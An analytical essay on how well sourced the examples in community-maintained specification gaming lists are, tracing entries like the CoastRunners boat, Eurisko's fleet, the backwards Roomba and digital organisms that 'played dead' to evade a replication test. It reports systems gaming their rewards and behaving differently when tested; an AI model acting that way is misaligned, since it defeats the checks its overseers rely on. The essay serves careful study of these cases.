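# Sourcing standards in community-maintained lists of specification gaming examples

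## What the lists are and how examples get into them

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues defined the term this way in *Specification gaming* (2020), a post for the AI laboratory DeepMind, and compared the behaviour to a student getting the right answers by copying a classmate's homework without learning anything. Many researchers say "reward hacking" for much the same thing.

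Several people have collected examples of AI systems doing this. The best-known collection is the master list, a crowdsourced spreadsheet that the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna has kept since April 2018. Researchers and writers use such lists as evidence that objectives are hard to specify, so their argument depends on the examples being true. The early examples are still in use. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a September 2026 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats them as the simple end of a progression that runs up to coordinated cyberattacks by AI systems.

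The usual example is a boat-racing agent. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how they trained a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward) to play the game CoastRunners. Most people who play it try to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would adequately reflect racing performance when they included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Its score averaged about 20 percent above that of human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other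 boats and went the wrong way.

This example is about as well documented as any, because the people who ran the system wrote the account and published a clip. Even so, one detail changed in the retelling. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the agent received a "shaping reward" for hitting the targets, an extra reward along the way that makes the real goal easier to learn. In OpenAI's account, the reward was the game's own score, which the experimenters used unchanged. The agent circles in both versions, but they differ slightly on who made the mistake and what kind of mistake it was.

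### From scattered lists to one spreadsheet

Before April 2018, examples were scattered across several sources. The writer Gwern Branwen kept a good number on a page called *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which investigates a much-told story about a neural network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned the time of day instead. Branwen concluded that this probably never happened, and offered alternative examples in a section that became one of the master list's largest sources. Alex Irpan included some examples in a February 2018 blog post on the difficulties of reinforcement learning. Stuart Armstrong had started a collection on the forum LessWrong, and Catherine Olsson had gathered others. In academic research, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected anecdotes from people who work with evolutionary algorithms, which breed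 candidate solutions and keep the ones that score best on a "fitness function".

Krakovna merged these into what she called a master list. In her announcement, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), she said that she meant it to be comprehensive and up to date, and linked a public form where anyone could submit missing examples. She described specification gaming as a "somewhat vague category" and said the list is for behaviours that are clearly hacks, as opposed to merely poor solutions.

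A mirrored copy of the spreadsheet shows how many examples came through each route. The copy is a CSV file in a Git repository titled *Specification Gaming Examples*, and it has 62 entries. The table groups them by the credit column, which records how each example reached Krakovna. An entry with several credits counts once.

| Route into the master list | Entries in the archived copy |
|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues (12 as credit, 2 as original source with no credit) | 14 |
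| Gwern Branwen's page, twice jointly with others | 10 |
| Alex Irpan's blog post | 2 |
| Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post, once jointly with Catherine Olsson | 2 |
| Anonymous submissions through the form | 4 |
| Named individuals, one Tumblr blog and one set of conference talks | 24 |
| No credit given | 6 |

Just under half of the entries came from someone else's list. Those examples passed through at least one other list, and sometimes two, between the original source and the master list. Among the named individuals, a few account for many of the entries. Jan Leike, then a colleague of Krakovna's at DeepMind, has five and Rohin Shah has three. Some of the 24 presumably also used the form, but the column doesn't record that.

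The list held 30 examples when Krakovna posted it. In a later review of the post, she counted 20 more submitted through the form. That review seems to be part of a retrospective vote on LessWrong's 2018 posts, whose results appeared on 24 January 2020, so the total of about 50 probably dates from late 2019 or early 2020. By 21 April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues were citing "around 60 examples". In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she cites over 70 empirical examples of specification gaming, but the interview is undated and she does not tie the number to the spreadsheet, so it is a weak basis for a current count.

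The archived copy is old, and anyone who quotes it should say so. Its newest example, a simulated cheetah that spins, dates from 2021, and the next most recent ones are from 2019. The file may be a year or more newer than the cheetah example, because its header row links to a sister list on goal misgeneralisation, where a system receives correct rewards and still learns the wrong goal. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues presented their work on that subject in October 2022, in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, which hints that the copy was made around then or later. It has no examples from the reasoning models and coding agents that dominate recent reports of reward hacking.

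Some entries have probably been removed from the list. In November 2018, the Kottke blog post *How AI Agents Cheat* quoted several entries, including one that begins "AI trained to classify". That entry is not in the archived copy. Krakovna may have decided that it was not specification gaming, or someone may have doubted the story. We can't tell which from the spreadsheet.

The wording of the entries has changed too. The 2018 announcement thanked Branwen, Olsson, Irpan and others. A later version of the same blog post, copied in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* as it stood on 20 March 2026, also thanks Joel Lehman and gives special thanks to Peter Vamplew for help in writing "more structured and informative descriptions". In the archived copy of the list, only the two entries on GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, put the evaluation metric and the solution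 on separate lines, while the rest are free prose. Vamplew's revision therefore probably came after the archived copy, and a sentence quoted from that copy may no longer be in the live list.

### What the columns can tell a reader

Each entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* has eight cells: title, description, video or image, authors, original source, a link to that source, credit, and a link for the credit.

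The title is just a short label, such as "Boat race" or "Tetris pass". The description, usually a sentence or two, says what the system did and often what the designer wanted. A dozen or so descriptions are wholly or partly quoted from the source. The others are summaries, and a reader cannot tell whether they came from the submitter, a feeder list or Krakovna, or whether the writer had the source open. The entry on an agent that makes a key reappear in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has a note in brackets that this may be an intended feature of the game, with a link to a discussion. So at least once somebody raised a problem, and it was added to the description because the list had no other place for it.

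Of the 62 entries, 28 link to a video or image. These are good evidence that the system behaved as described at least once, but they don't show how often it did so or what the agent was rewarded for. Without knowing the reward, a viewer who sees a boat going in circles can't tell whether the agent is gaming its specification or hasn't learned to steer.

The authors column often contains a citation, with a surname and a year, but the name may belong to the person who saw the behaviour or to someone who wrote about it. The reader has to open the source to find out which. For example, two entries concern Eurisko, a program of the early 1980s that won a war-game tournament by exploiting the rules. Both link to the same magazine article as their original source, but one lists the authors as "Johnson, 1984", the journalist, and the other as "Lenat, 1983", the man who built the program. Other entries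 list a news outlet (Kotaku) or a company (Unity) in this column.

The most important columns for checking an entry are the original source and its link. Every entry has both. Most of the sources are papers, but they also include a tweet and a comment on the forum Hacker News. A filled cell shows that someone named a document, but it doesn't establish that the document contains the story, that the story there matches the description, or that the document's author witnessed the events.

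The last pair of columns is confusingly headed "Source / Credit", so the word "source" refers to two different things in the same row. The credit records who passed the example on, which helps readers trace how it reached the list. For the 12 entries that credit Lehman and colleagues, the link leads to a second and often fuller account. The four anonymous submissions give readers no one to ask. In a few rows, such as the one for Vamplew's line-following robot, the credited person also wrote the source, so the credit gives some indication of how close the submitter was to the events.

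The spreadsheet has no columns for when an entry was added, whether the account is first-hand, whether anyone checked the description against the source, or what happened to entries that are no longer on the list. A careful curator may know all of this, but readers can't learn it from the spreadsheet.

### What the curator does

In the review of her post, Krakovna credited the makers of the feeder lists and the people who used the form with finding and summarising examples. She said her own work was to put the examples into a common format, clarify or shorten some of the summaries, and decide whether each example fitted the definition or was merely surprising. She estimated that creating and maintaining the list had taken her around ten hours so far.

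That account doesn't describe any check on whether the examples are true. Deciding whether an example fits only means judging whether it would be specification gaming if it happened. Neither the announcement nor the review mentions comparing the summary with the original source, writing to the researchers, or rejecting a submission because nobody could confirm it. She may well have done some of this without mentioning it, and an AI researcher who handles a paper by colleagues has a fair sense of whether it is sound. But ten hours across some 50 entries is twelve minutes each, including the time spent building the spreadsheet, which is enough to glance at each source but not to read it.

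Krakovna offered the list as a resource for "research and discussion" and didn't promise that the examples were verified. She mentioned the ten hours because she was pleased that so little work had had so much effect. But readers treated the examples as verified. One commenter on the same post wrote that before the list existed, they had to think up examples on the spot when talking about AI risk, and could never be sure that they had really happened. The list gave them cases "that I knew had actually happened", each with an original source to look up if the other person wanted one.

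The commenter is right about the second half of the claim, since the sources are there, but the first half doesn't follow from anything in Krakovna's description of her work. The commenter had a set of cases that other people had reported, with references to the reports. The difference may never matter for most entries, because the report is a paper by the people who ran the experiment, but the commenter was equally confident about the whole list. Another reader of *Specification gaming examples in AI* was more guarded and praised such records "insofar as it's accurate".

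How much harm a false entry would do depends on how people use the list. Krakovna uses it to show how many cases there are. People shown a single case tend to answer that one can just close that loophole, and fifty cases make that answer much harder to give. That argument would still hold without two or three of the entries. But someone who brings up one example in conversation, as the commenter does, relies on that example being true, and a journalist who picks the funniest three relies on each of them.

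### A collection that claims to have checked

Lehman and colleagues took a different approach because they worried that stories about evolutionary algorithms finding solutions their designers hadn't intended were spread by word of mouth, which they called "prone to error and outright loss". They explained that researchers seldom publish these stories because they fix the bug and move on, and because scientific papers conventionally report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one.

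The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of the digital evolution field. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they called a "greatest hits" collection, which represents the work of over 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author of the paper. The organisers took that arrangement from Tim Taylor, who had used it for another article.

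The paper's abstract says that the contributors provided first-hand accounts and that the collection is "fact-checked". The discussion adds that one motive was to "collect and validate the true stories from the original scientists". The paper never describes the checking. It doesn't say who did it, what they compared with what, or whether they asked for code, logs or a second witness. Nor does it say how many of the 58 or more submissions left out had failed a check and how many were just less entertaining. The closest it comes to discussing testimony is an argument that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. They surely are, but that doesn't show that they remember the fitness function correctly.

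Co-authorship partly makes up for the lack of a described procedure, because contributors put their names to their stories in front of dozens of colleagues, some of whom knew the systems in question. For example, Charles Ofria's anecdote about digital organisms that "played dead" in a test environment to avoid deletion arose during research that led to a five-author paper in *Nature*. Two of his co-authors on that paper, Richard Lenski and Christoph Adami, also signed the collection and could have objected if he had got the story badly wrong. Many anecdotes also come with a reference to a published paper or a link to a video. However, some of the anecdotes are old, and even someone who was there may misremember details after two decades. Karl Sims's creatures that fell over instead of walking date from work he published in 1994, and the tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents by making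 moves absurdly far away competed in a university class in 1997.

"First-hand" also doesn't describe every case in the text. One passage retells Adrian Thompson's experiment with an evolved circuit that stopped working properly when he disabled parts with no connection to the rest. The retelling is a comparison inside someone else's anecdote and cites Thompson's published paper, but readers have to check the author list to notice that he is not a co-author. Nothing suggests that the retelling is wrong, but any assurance of its accuracy comes from Thompson's paper.

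The master list took 14 entries from this collection, all from two of the collection's four categories, misspecified fitness functions and the accidental discovery of bugs. People disagree about whether exploiting a bug counts as gaming the specification. These 14 entries are among the better-attested ones in the spreadsheet, because in most cases someone who worked on the system has put their name to a version of the story, but in the archived copy they look the same as the anonymous submissions.

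## Tracing an entry to the person who saw it happen

The spreadsheet has no column that separates first-hand accounts from retellings, so a reader who needs to know which one an entry rests on has to trace it. A first-hand account comes from someone who ran the system or saw the behaviour, and a second-hand account from someone who heard or read about it. The work goes in this order:

1. Read the credit field. If the credit goes to another list, open that list's version too, because it may have names or details that the entry leaves out.
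2. Open the original source and find the passage that tells the story. If the link is dead, search for the title or look for a saved copy of the page. A dead link is no evidence against the story.
3. Ask who observed the behaviour. Look for a sentence in which the writer claims to have run the system or watched it run.
4. If the writer got the story from someone else, follow the citation and ask the same question about the next document.
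5. Stop at a first-hand account, or where a writer gives no source. Note where the trail ended and when you looked.

Most of the judgement goes into deciding who observed the behaviour. A linked research paper may not settle this, because researchers often retell other people's stories to motivate their own work. A paper is a first-hand account only where it describes a system its authors ran themselves. Whether an account is reliable is a separate question, so a forum comment is first-hand if the person who ran the experiment wrote it, even though nobody has reviewed it and it may leave out everything a reader would want to check.

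Few writers separate hearsay from what they saw as clearly as Alex Irpan did in the blog post that was a source for the master list. He told three stories about badly chosen rewards, which came from a coworker, a friend and a researcher's talk. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces the passage, in which he warns that all three are second-hand and that he has seen no videos of them. None of the three is in the archived copy of the list, and both entries that credit Irpan link to papers. Krakovna may have left out the untraceable stories on purpose, or perhaps nobody submitted them.

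When Branwen looked for the origin of the tank story, the writers who cited anything cited a fairly recent book, and the chain of citations ended there. True stories usually leave more evidence than that. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* compares it with the tale that the founders of AI expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. That tale leads back to a real document, a 1955 proposal for ten people to spend two months making progress on one or more problems. The popular version badly distorts the proposal, but a reader can still recognise the story in it.

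Branwen and several others searched for the source of the tank story for more than five years, so their failure to find one is meaningful evidence that none exists. A failed half-hour search by one person would be very little evidence.

### What the entries link to

The count below sorts the 62 entries in the archived copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, by where the original source link leads, not by the title and authors listed in the entry. "Paper" covers any research article, including preprints and conference papers, peer-reviewed or not. A laboratory blog belongs to a company or a university research group, and a personal blog to an individual. A project page presents a single piece of work. Each entry counts once, even when several share a source.

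| Kind of source | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 40 | Bicycle, Soccer, Logic gate |
| Laboratory blog | 7 | Boat race, Hide-and-seek |
| Personal blog | 3 | Minitaur, Road Runner |
| Video | 3 | Ceiling |
| Press article | 3 | Both Eurisko entries, Superweapons |
| Project page | 2 | Pancake, Long legs |
| Slides | 1 | Go pass |
| Code issue | 1 | Block moving |
| Social media post | 1 | Roomba |
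| Forum comment | 1 | Timing attack |

These figures come from an old copy of the list and depend on the counting rules. The entries on Pong and on a robot hand both name a paper but link to a laboratory's blog post about it, so a count by title would give 42 papers. The "Football" entry's title field describes a conference presentation, but its link leads to a paper, and the behaviour may have come up only in the talk.

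A recount of the credit column gives the same figures as the table in the previous section.

The spreadsheet has fewer sources than entries. Of the 40 entries sourced to papers, three come from Karl Sims's 1994 paper on evolved creatures, three from a 2018 paper on learning rewards from human preferences, and two each from four other papers, which leaves 32 different papers. The two Eurisko entries also share an article, so the whole spreadsheet draws on 53 documents.

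The kind of source is only a rough guide to how close the writer was to the events. The "Ceiling" entry links to a YouTube video by Jesús Higueras, whom the entry also credits, so the video probably records his own experiment. The "Block moving" entry links to a bug report on GitHub, where people usually describe what happened on their own machines. The press articles are the weakest here, because journalists normally get the story from someone else.

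Three of the four anonymous submissions in this copy link to papers, and the fourth links to slides about a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo, apparently written by the person who did the work. Anonymous submissions are therefore not the worst sourced entries here, and readers don't need to know who submitted an entry if its source gives enough evidence.

### When one list feeds another

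Appearing in several lists does not usually make an example better attested. The circuit that needed a disconnected logic gate appears in the archived copy by way of Irpan, on Branwen's page, and in a retelling by Lehman and colleagues, but all three rely on Adrian Thompson's own publication, so they report a single observation. *Specification Gaming Examples* dates that publication to 1997, while *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* lists it under the same title but dates it to 1996.

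The descriptions often aren't independent of each other either. Several of the ten entries that credit Branwen use the wording of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The bicycle entry, about an agent that learned to ride in circles around its goal, matches Branwen's sentence word for word. The soccer and timing attack entries differ only in small changes such as punctuation and dropped attributions. The entry on planners that exploit a learned model omits only Branwen's last two words, "using teleportation".

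For these entries, the master list repeats the feeder list's description rather than drawing on a second reading of the source. If Branwen misread a paper, the master list probably has the same mistake, and so does anyone who copied the sentence from there. The same applies to the 14 examples that came through Lehman and colleagues, where any error their fact-checking missed was passed on to everyone who relied on their account. The entries still rest on different experiments by different people, which is what matters for the claim that this behaviour is common. But a reader who finds one serious error in an entry from a feeder list has reason to check the others from that list more carefully.

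Two similar stories can also describe separate events, and then they do support each other. One of Irpan's second-hand stories concerns a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point above a table. The table wasn't anchored, so the arm learned to slam it until the target moved. In the archived copy's "Block moving" entry, a simulated arm that is supposed to slide a block across a table moves the table instead. The tasks differ, and so do the sources, since Irpan heard his story from a friend and the other comes from a public bug report by someone named Chopra. The bug report makes the friend's story easier to believe, though it doesn't confirm it.

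### The vibrating soccer robot

According to the master list, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball would get to it and "vibrate", touching it as fast as possible. Touching the ball was meant as an intermediate step towards playing well, but if each touch earns a reward, staying next to the ball and touching it repeatedly earns more than kicking it away. The entry lists "Ng et al, 1999" as the authors and links to their paper, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*.

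A reader who stops there will wrongly conclude that Ng and colleagues trained the robot. The credit field leads to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which has the same sentence but credits David Andre and Astro Teller, as reported in Ng and colleagues. The mistake is easy to make because the paper is about which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged, and a story about an extra reward that backfired fits that subject. The master list copied the sentence but dropped Andre and Teller's names, so its entry doesn't show that the paper's account is second-hand.

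Still, this is good second-hand evidence, because researchers in the same field put the story in print and attributed it to two people who could have objected. The next step is to check the paper's source for the story. If it is a publication by Andre and Teller, the trace can end with that first-hand account. If it is a conversation, someone would have to ask them, and neither list mentions anyone having done so. A satisfactory answer would include the exact reward, whether the robot was physical or simulated, and ideally a recording.

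Rebuilding the set-up in a simulator and rewarding an agent for every touch would be easy, but it wouldn't show what Andre and Teller's robot did. The agent would very likely vibrate, which would show only that the reward has the effect described, and few people doubt that.

### The timing attack

In this entry, a genetic algorithm that was supposed to classify images instead evolved a way to infer their labels from where they were stored on the hard drive. This is possible because a spinning hard drive takes longer to fetch some files than others, depending on where they sit on the disk. If someone saves all the images of one class before those of the other, the classes may end up in different places, and a program that can measure loading times could guess the labels without looking at the pixels.

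*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gives only a link to the forum Hacker News for the story, with no author or date. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes the comment to "Ierymenko, 2013" and names the article under discussion, which was about employee ranking at Microsoft. So somebody presumably opened the link and checked who had written the comment.

The setting suggests that the story came up in passing, perhaps to illustrate how people game a ranking system, but that doesn't count against it. If Ierymenko ran the algorithm, the comment is a first-hand account and the trace is complete after one click. If he heard about it from a colleague, the comment is second-hand and probably can't be traced further, because people rarely give references in forum comments. Neither list quotes him, so a reader has to open the comment to find out which it is. The name in the authors column isn't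 enough to tell, as the soccer entry shows.

The two lists establish little more than that a named person told this story in 2013. They don't give the date of the experiment, the images, the fitness function or the number of runs. The biggest omission is how the program measured time. An image classifier normally receives pixels and has no access to a clock, so something unusual about the set-up must have given it one.

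If the experimenter only guessed at the timing explanation because the classifier scored suspiciously well, his evidence is much weaker than if he had shuffled the files on the disk, or loaded them all into memory first, and seen the accuracy fall to chance. The original code and a note of such a test would confirm the story, but neither list records any attempt to get them.

### The Roomba that drove backwards

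Someone using the name Custard Smingleigh, presumably a pseudonym, connected a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum, rewarding the network for speed and penalising it for hitting the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a tweet as the original source. Twitter encodes the posting time in the number in a tweet's address, which dates this one to 8 November 2018.

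The entry credits a Tumblr blog called Butterfly in the Well. The Tumblr post's address begins with the names of two other accounts, which usually means that the blogger was passing on a post others had already shared. So there were probably several people between Smingleigh and the master list. They matter little, though, because the entry links to the tweet itself and quotes it in the first person. In form, this is as direct a first-hand account as any in the spreadsheet.

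But the wording of the quotation varies. The master list has "my Roomba" and says it "learnt" to drive backwards, while *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* has "Roomba 650" and "learned". Both versions are presented as Smingleigh's exact words, but they can't both be exact copies of the same text. Somebody may have changed the spelling and dropped or added the model number, or Smingleigh may have told the story more than once. A reader can settle it by comparing both versions with the tweet, and anyone who quotes the story should copy the tweet.

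The difference doesn't affect the point of the story, but it shows that a detail can be added to or dropped from a passage that is still presented as a direct quotation. The model number is also one of the few details an outsider could check, since it determines which sensors the robot had and how a computer could connect to it.

The set-up itself is plausible. In a separate project, *RoombaNet*, a hobbyist mounted a small Linux computer on a Roomba and used a neural network to control the robot. The computer read the Roomba's sensors and drove it through the manufacturer's serial interface. This shows only that a hobbyist could build such a set-up.

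The quoted text also doesn't say how Smingleigh measured speed. For the trick to work, the reward must have counted backward as well as forward motion. If the speed was measured from the wheels, a Roomba reversing into a wall could keep earning reward while its wheels slipped. A short video, the code or a log of the rewards would confirm the story, but neither list mentions any of these. Someone else could repeat the experiment in a weekend with an old Roomba, but success would show only that the behavior is possible. The only evidence that it happened is one person's word, which there seems to be no strong reason to doubt and little to check against.

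### The Eurisko fleet

Douglas Lenat entered Eurisko's fleet in the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, part of the science fiction game Traveller. Players had to design a war fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. According to the master list, Eurisko won two years in a row with fleets that exploited loopholes, for example by buying a very large number of "stationary and defenseless ships". The list gives Lenat as the author but links to a journalist's account, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

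The entry names Lenat, who was at the 1981 tournament, but links to an account by Johnson, who interviewed him three years later and also quoted from his published papers. Johnson doesn't claim to have been there, so his account is second-hand, though it quotes Lenat at length. The next document in the chain is Lenat's 1983 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

It also misdescribes the fleet. According to Johnson, Eurisko's designs favoured defence over offence. Most of its 96 ships were slow and clumsy because of their heavy armour, and had many small weapons instead of a few big guns. Most of its opponents had about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships. In the first battle, Eurisko lost 50 of its 96 ships and its opponent lost 19 of its 20. Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit, so it could survive even if the enemy sank all the others.

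Traveller players have found evidence that doesn't depend on Johnson. In the forum thread *Eurisko and TCS*, Pete was researching both tournaments 35 years later and had a list of the 1981 fleet from a Traveller magazine. A transcription by collins355, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, lists 75 armoured missile ships in the main battle line, each with an agility of 2. Another player in Pete's thread quoted the tournament rules, which required every ship to be capable of at least 1-G acceleration, so a fleet of stationary ships couldn't have entered.

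The phrase "stationary and defenseless" probably came from Lenat. In a 2009 article by Malcolm Gladwell, Lenat recalled small ships with powerful weapons, no defence and no mobility, which just sat there. That is much closer to the entry than anything in the article it links to. If this is the origin, the error came from the person who saw it happen, recalling it 28 years later, and what he published at the time is the better source.

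The phrase may instead describe the second fleet. A player in the thread read Lenat's paper as hinting that the 1982 design relied on offence. Pete couldn't find a list of that fleet, and nobody in the thread could supply one, so the 1982 half of the entry is harder to check than the 1981 half. The players also weren't sure what rules applied that year. The blog post *Note to Self* (2025) describes the same trouble with the basic facts, which it says were drifting into legend.

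It is harder to establish how much of this Eurisko did. Lenat left the program running overnight, read the results in the morning, encouraged the promising ideas and removed mistakes. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%. He added that the program had come up with all the innovative designs. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* argued that Lenat had probably won the tournament himself, using Eurisko for tedious calculations.

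One of the disputed tricks may also have been Lenat's. A critic in Pete's thread complained that the fleet met the travel requirement only by abusing drop tanks, which are fuel tanks that a ship can discard. The player who quoted the rules replied that this was legal, and that Lenat seemed to present it in his article as his own idea. This matters because the list is of things that AI systems did, and loopholes found by a man and a program together would be a different, though still interesting, example from the one in the spreadsheet.

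For decades nobody outside could examine Eurisko, because Lenat kept the source code to himself and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, after his death, White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* described finding it in SAILDART, an archive of old Stanford computer files. A password had protected Lenat's directories there during his lifetime. They contained Eurisko and an earlier program called AM, along with files related to Traveller. Another programmer soon got Eurisko running with almost no changes, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running it on a modern machine.

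That shows there was a working program, but it doesn't confirm the story about the fleet. Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports using the code to design a fleet. A proper test would give the program the 1981 rules and the Traveller concepts that Lenat gave it, 146 of them by Johnson's count, and let it run without a human choosing among its ideas. Lenat's version needed about 10,000 simulated battles of two to thirty minutes each. A modern computer could presumably run them much faster.

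If a new run of Eurisko arrived at a swarm of armoured ships without Lenat's help, the entry would be much stronger. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the run might lack Lenat's contribution, which he put at 60 percent of the win, or just a file that nobody has found. Dated output from 1981 would be better evidence than a new run, and the Traveller files are the obvious place to look for it.

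*Review of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* (Hayes-Roth, 1983), a three-page report in Stanford's library, may also contain an assessment from the time. It is dated May 1983, when Lenat could be questioned and his code examined.

The other Eurisko entry, about a rule that inserted its own name as the creator of valuable discoveries, is easier to trace. It also links to Johnson, but *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gives a page number for the first-hand account in Lenat's 1983 article. That page had already supplied ten of the master list's other entries. The master list attributes the behavior to a "game-playing agent", whereas Johnson says only that the rule appeared "during one run" and doesn't connect it with any game.

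## Checking that the source says what the entry says

An entry can trace back to a reliable firsthand account and still be wrong, because the account may describe something else. The Eurisko fleet entry has a working link to a good article, but the ships in the article are nothing like the ones in the entry. The second check is therefore to compare the entry with its source and look for a passage that describes the same behaviour, in the same system, with the same cause.

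If an entry matches its source on the behaviour but not on the system, a reader may cite a physical robot that existed only in simulation. The cause of the behaviour matters most for these lists, because it determines whether the behaviour is specification gaming.

Entries fail this check in a few typical ways. The source may describe the research project in which the behaviour turned up but not the behaviour itself. It may describe the behaviour in less detail than the entry does, so the rest must have come from somewhere else. Someone may have told the story in a talk, while the entry links to the paper. Or the source may say that something can happen, while the entry's one-sentence summary says that it did.

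An entry that fails this check may still be true and well documented elsewhere, in which case the list only needs a better link. But a reader who follows the link and doesn't find the story there can't tell whether it was invented.

A text search is a good start, but failing to find the story that way doesn't show that it's missing, because researchers seldom describe their results in the list's words. Someone checking a paper should also read the methods, figure captions and any supplementary material, since odd behaviour often appears there. If the entry quotes its source, searching for the quoted words answers most of the question in a minute.

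### Why the paper often lacks the story

Entries taken from Lehman and colleagues' collection deserve particular suspicion, because the paper an entry cites may not mention the behavior it describes. Lehman and colleagues say that most surprises of this kind never reach a published paper, yet 12 of the master list's 14 entries from the collection cite some other paper as the original source. The other two, on superimposed carbon atoms and the tic-tac-toe player, cite the collection itself.

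This probably happens because Lehman and colleagues' collection often gives a reference in the sentence that introduces a research project, then describes the surprise without one. Someone filling in the source column would naturally copy that reference. In the anecdote about the video game NERO, for example, the reference follows the introduction of the game, before the part about robots wiggling up walls. The robots did this during development, before the team released a polished version in 2005. The "Walking up walls" entry links to a 2005 paper on the game, which may or may not mention the wiggling.

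In the anecdote about the repair program GenProg, by contrast, the reference comes directly after the description of the trick, in which GenProg "fixed" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list. The paper is therefore much more likely to contain the story. Looking at where the reference appears takes seconds and is a reasonable way to decide which entries to check first.

### Playing dumb

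The "Playing dumb" entry is about digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. According to the entry, a researcher wanted to limit how fast they replicated. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, timed the mutant's copying in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and "play dead" in it. Performing certain tasks sped up their replication, and when he randomised the test inputs, they evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time, so some still passed the test.

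The entry cites a 2001 paper in *Nature* by Wilke and four colleagues. The paper's abstract describes a different experiment and doesn't mention a test environment, deleted mutants or organisms that play dead. The researchers evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant genotype from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When these pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower replicator always won once the rate was high enough, because mutations harmed it less.

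An abstract leaves out most of a paper, so the full text may still include the story. But the story doesn't fit the published experiment well. Charles Ofria, the researcher in the anecdote, deleted fast mutants to stop replication rates from rising, whereas the published comparison needed populations that had evolved different rates. His filter may have belonged to a separate attempt that the paper doesn't report.

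The collection by Lehman and colleagues is the right source for this entry because it includes the full story. In this story, they cite the *Nature* paper only for the research Ofria was doing at the time. They also cite it in an unrelated anecdote, for its findings.

The entry mostly matches that account, which includes the pause, the test, the playing dead and the second strategy. The second strategy worked because an organism that performed a task half of the time had a 50% chance of getting past the test.

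The entry simplifies Ofria's purpose. Organisms that perform tasks get to run their code faster, and limiting the replication rate was only a means of separating that advantage from robustness to harmful mutations. The entry also omits that the organisms could detect the test because Ofria had been giving them the same inputs there every time. The phrase "recognize when they were in the test environment" might lead a reader to imagine a less ordinary weakness.

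The worst omission is the ending. The entry stops after the organisms' second success, but Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. People tell this story as a warning about AI systems that behave differently when tested, and anyone who relies on the entry for that purpose will wrongly think he failed.

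### The creatures that fell, clapped and twitched

Three entries are about work by Karl Sims, who evolved creatures made of simulated blocks. In one, creatures bred for speed grow very tall and fall over. In another, they clap body parts together to exploit a bug in the collision detection, and in the third, they twitch to build up errors in the simulator. All three name "Evolved Virtual Creatures" as the source and link to a 1994 conference paper.

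Sims (1994) presents a video of about four minutes under the title *Evolved Virtual Creatures* and lists the conference paper separately as "Evolving Virtual Creatures". Confusing the two titles is a small mistake, but if the link dies, someone who searches for the title will find the wrong work.

In the paper, Sims says he selected walking creatures for speed and ignored vertical movement. He warns that it may be necessary to "prevent creatures from generating high velocities by simply falling over". To prevent this, he let each creature settle before the test, with no friction and no muscle forces, until its centre of mass stopped sinking.

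The entry says more than its source does. Sims doesn't mention tall creatures, and he never quite states that any creature fell over to gain speed. He describes a precaution, which the entry reports as something that happened. The precaution does sound like something he learned from experience, since few people would think of it in advance.

Lehman and colleagues give the details that are missing from the document the entry links to. In Sims's first attempts, a creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, in some cases somersaulting to travel further. Sims co-authored their collection, so the entry is well supported by it.

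A second paper that Sims published in 1994 does mention height, but it would not be a suitable replacement because the creatures in it have a different objective from the one in the entry. They compete in pairs for control of a cube. Taller creatures had to start further back, partly to discourage them from winning by just falling onto the cube.

The clapping entry has even less support in the linked paper. Sims warned that evolving creatures will inevitably exploit any bug that leaks energy, and even rounding errors, but he didn't describe a particular bug. Lehman and colleagues describe creatures evolving to jump that found they could throw themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together. The entry summarizes this fairly but leaves out the jumping. The word "clapping" isn't in their account and may come from Janelle Shane, whom the entry also credits.

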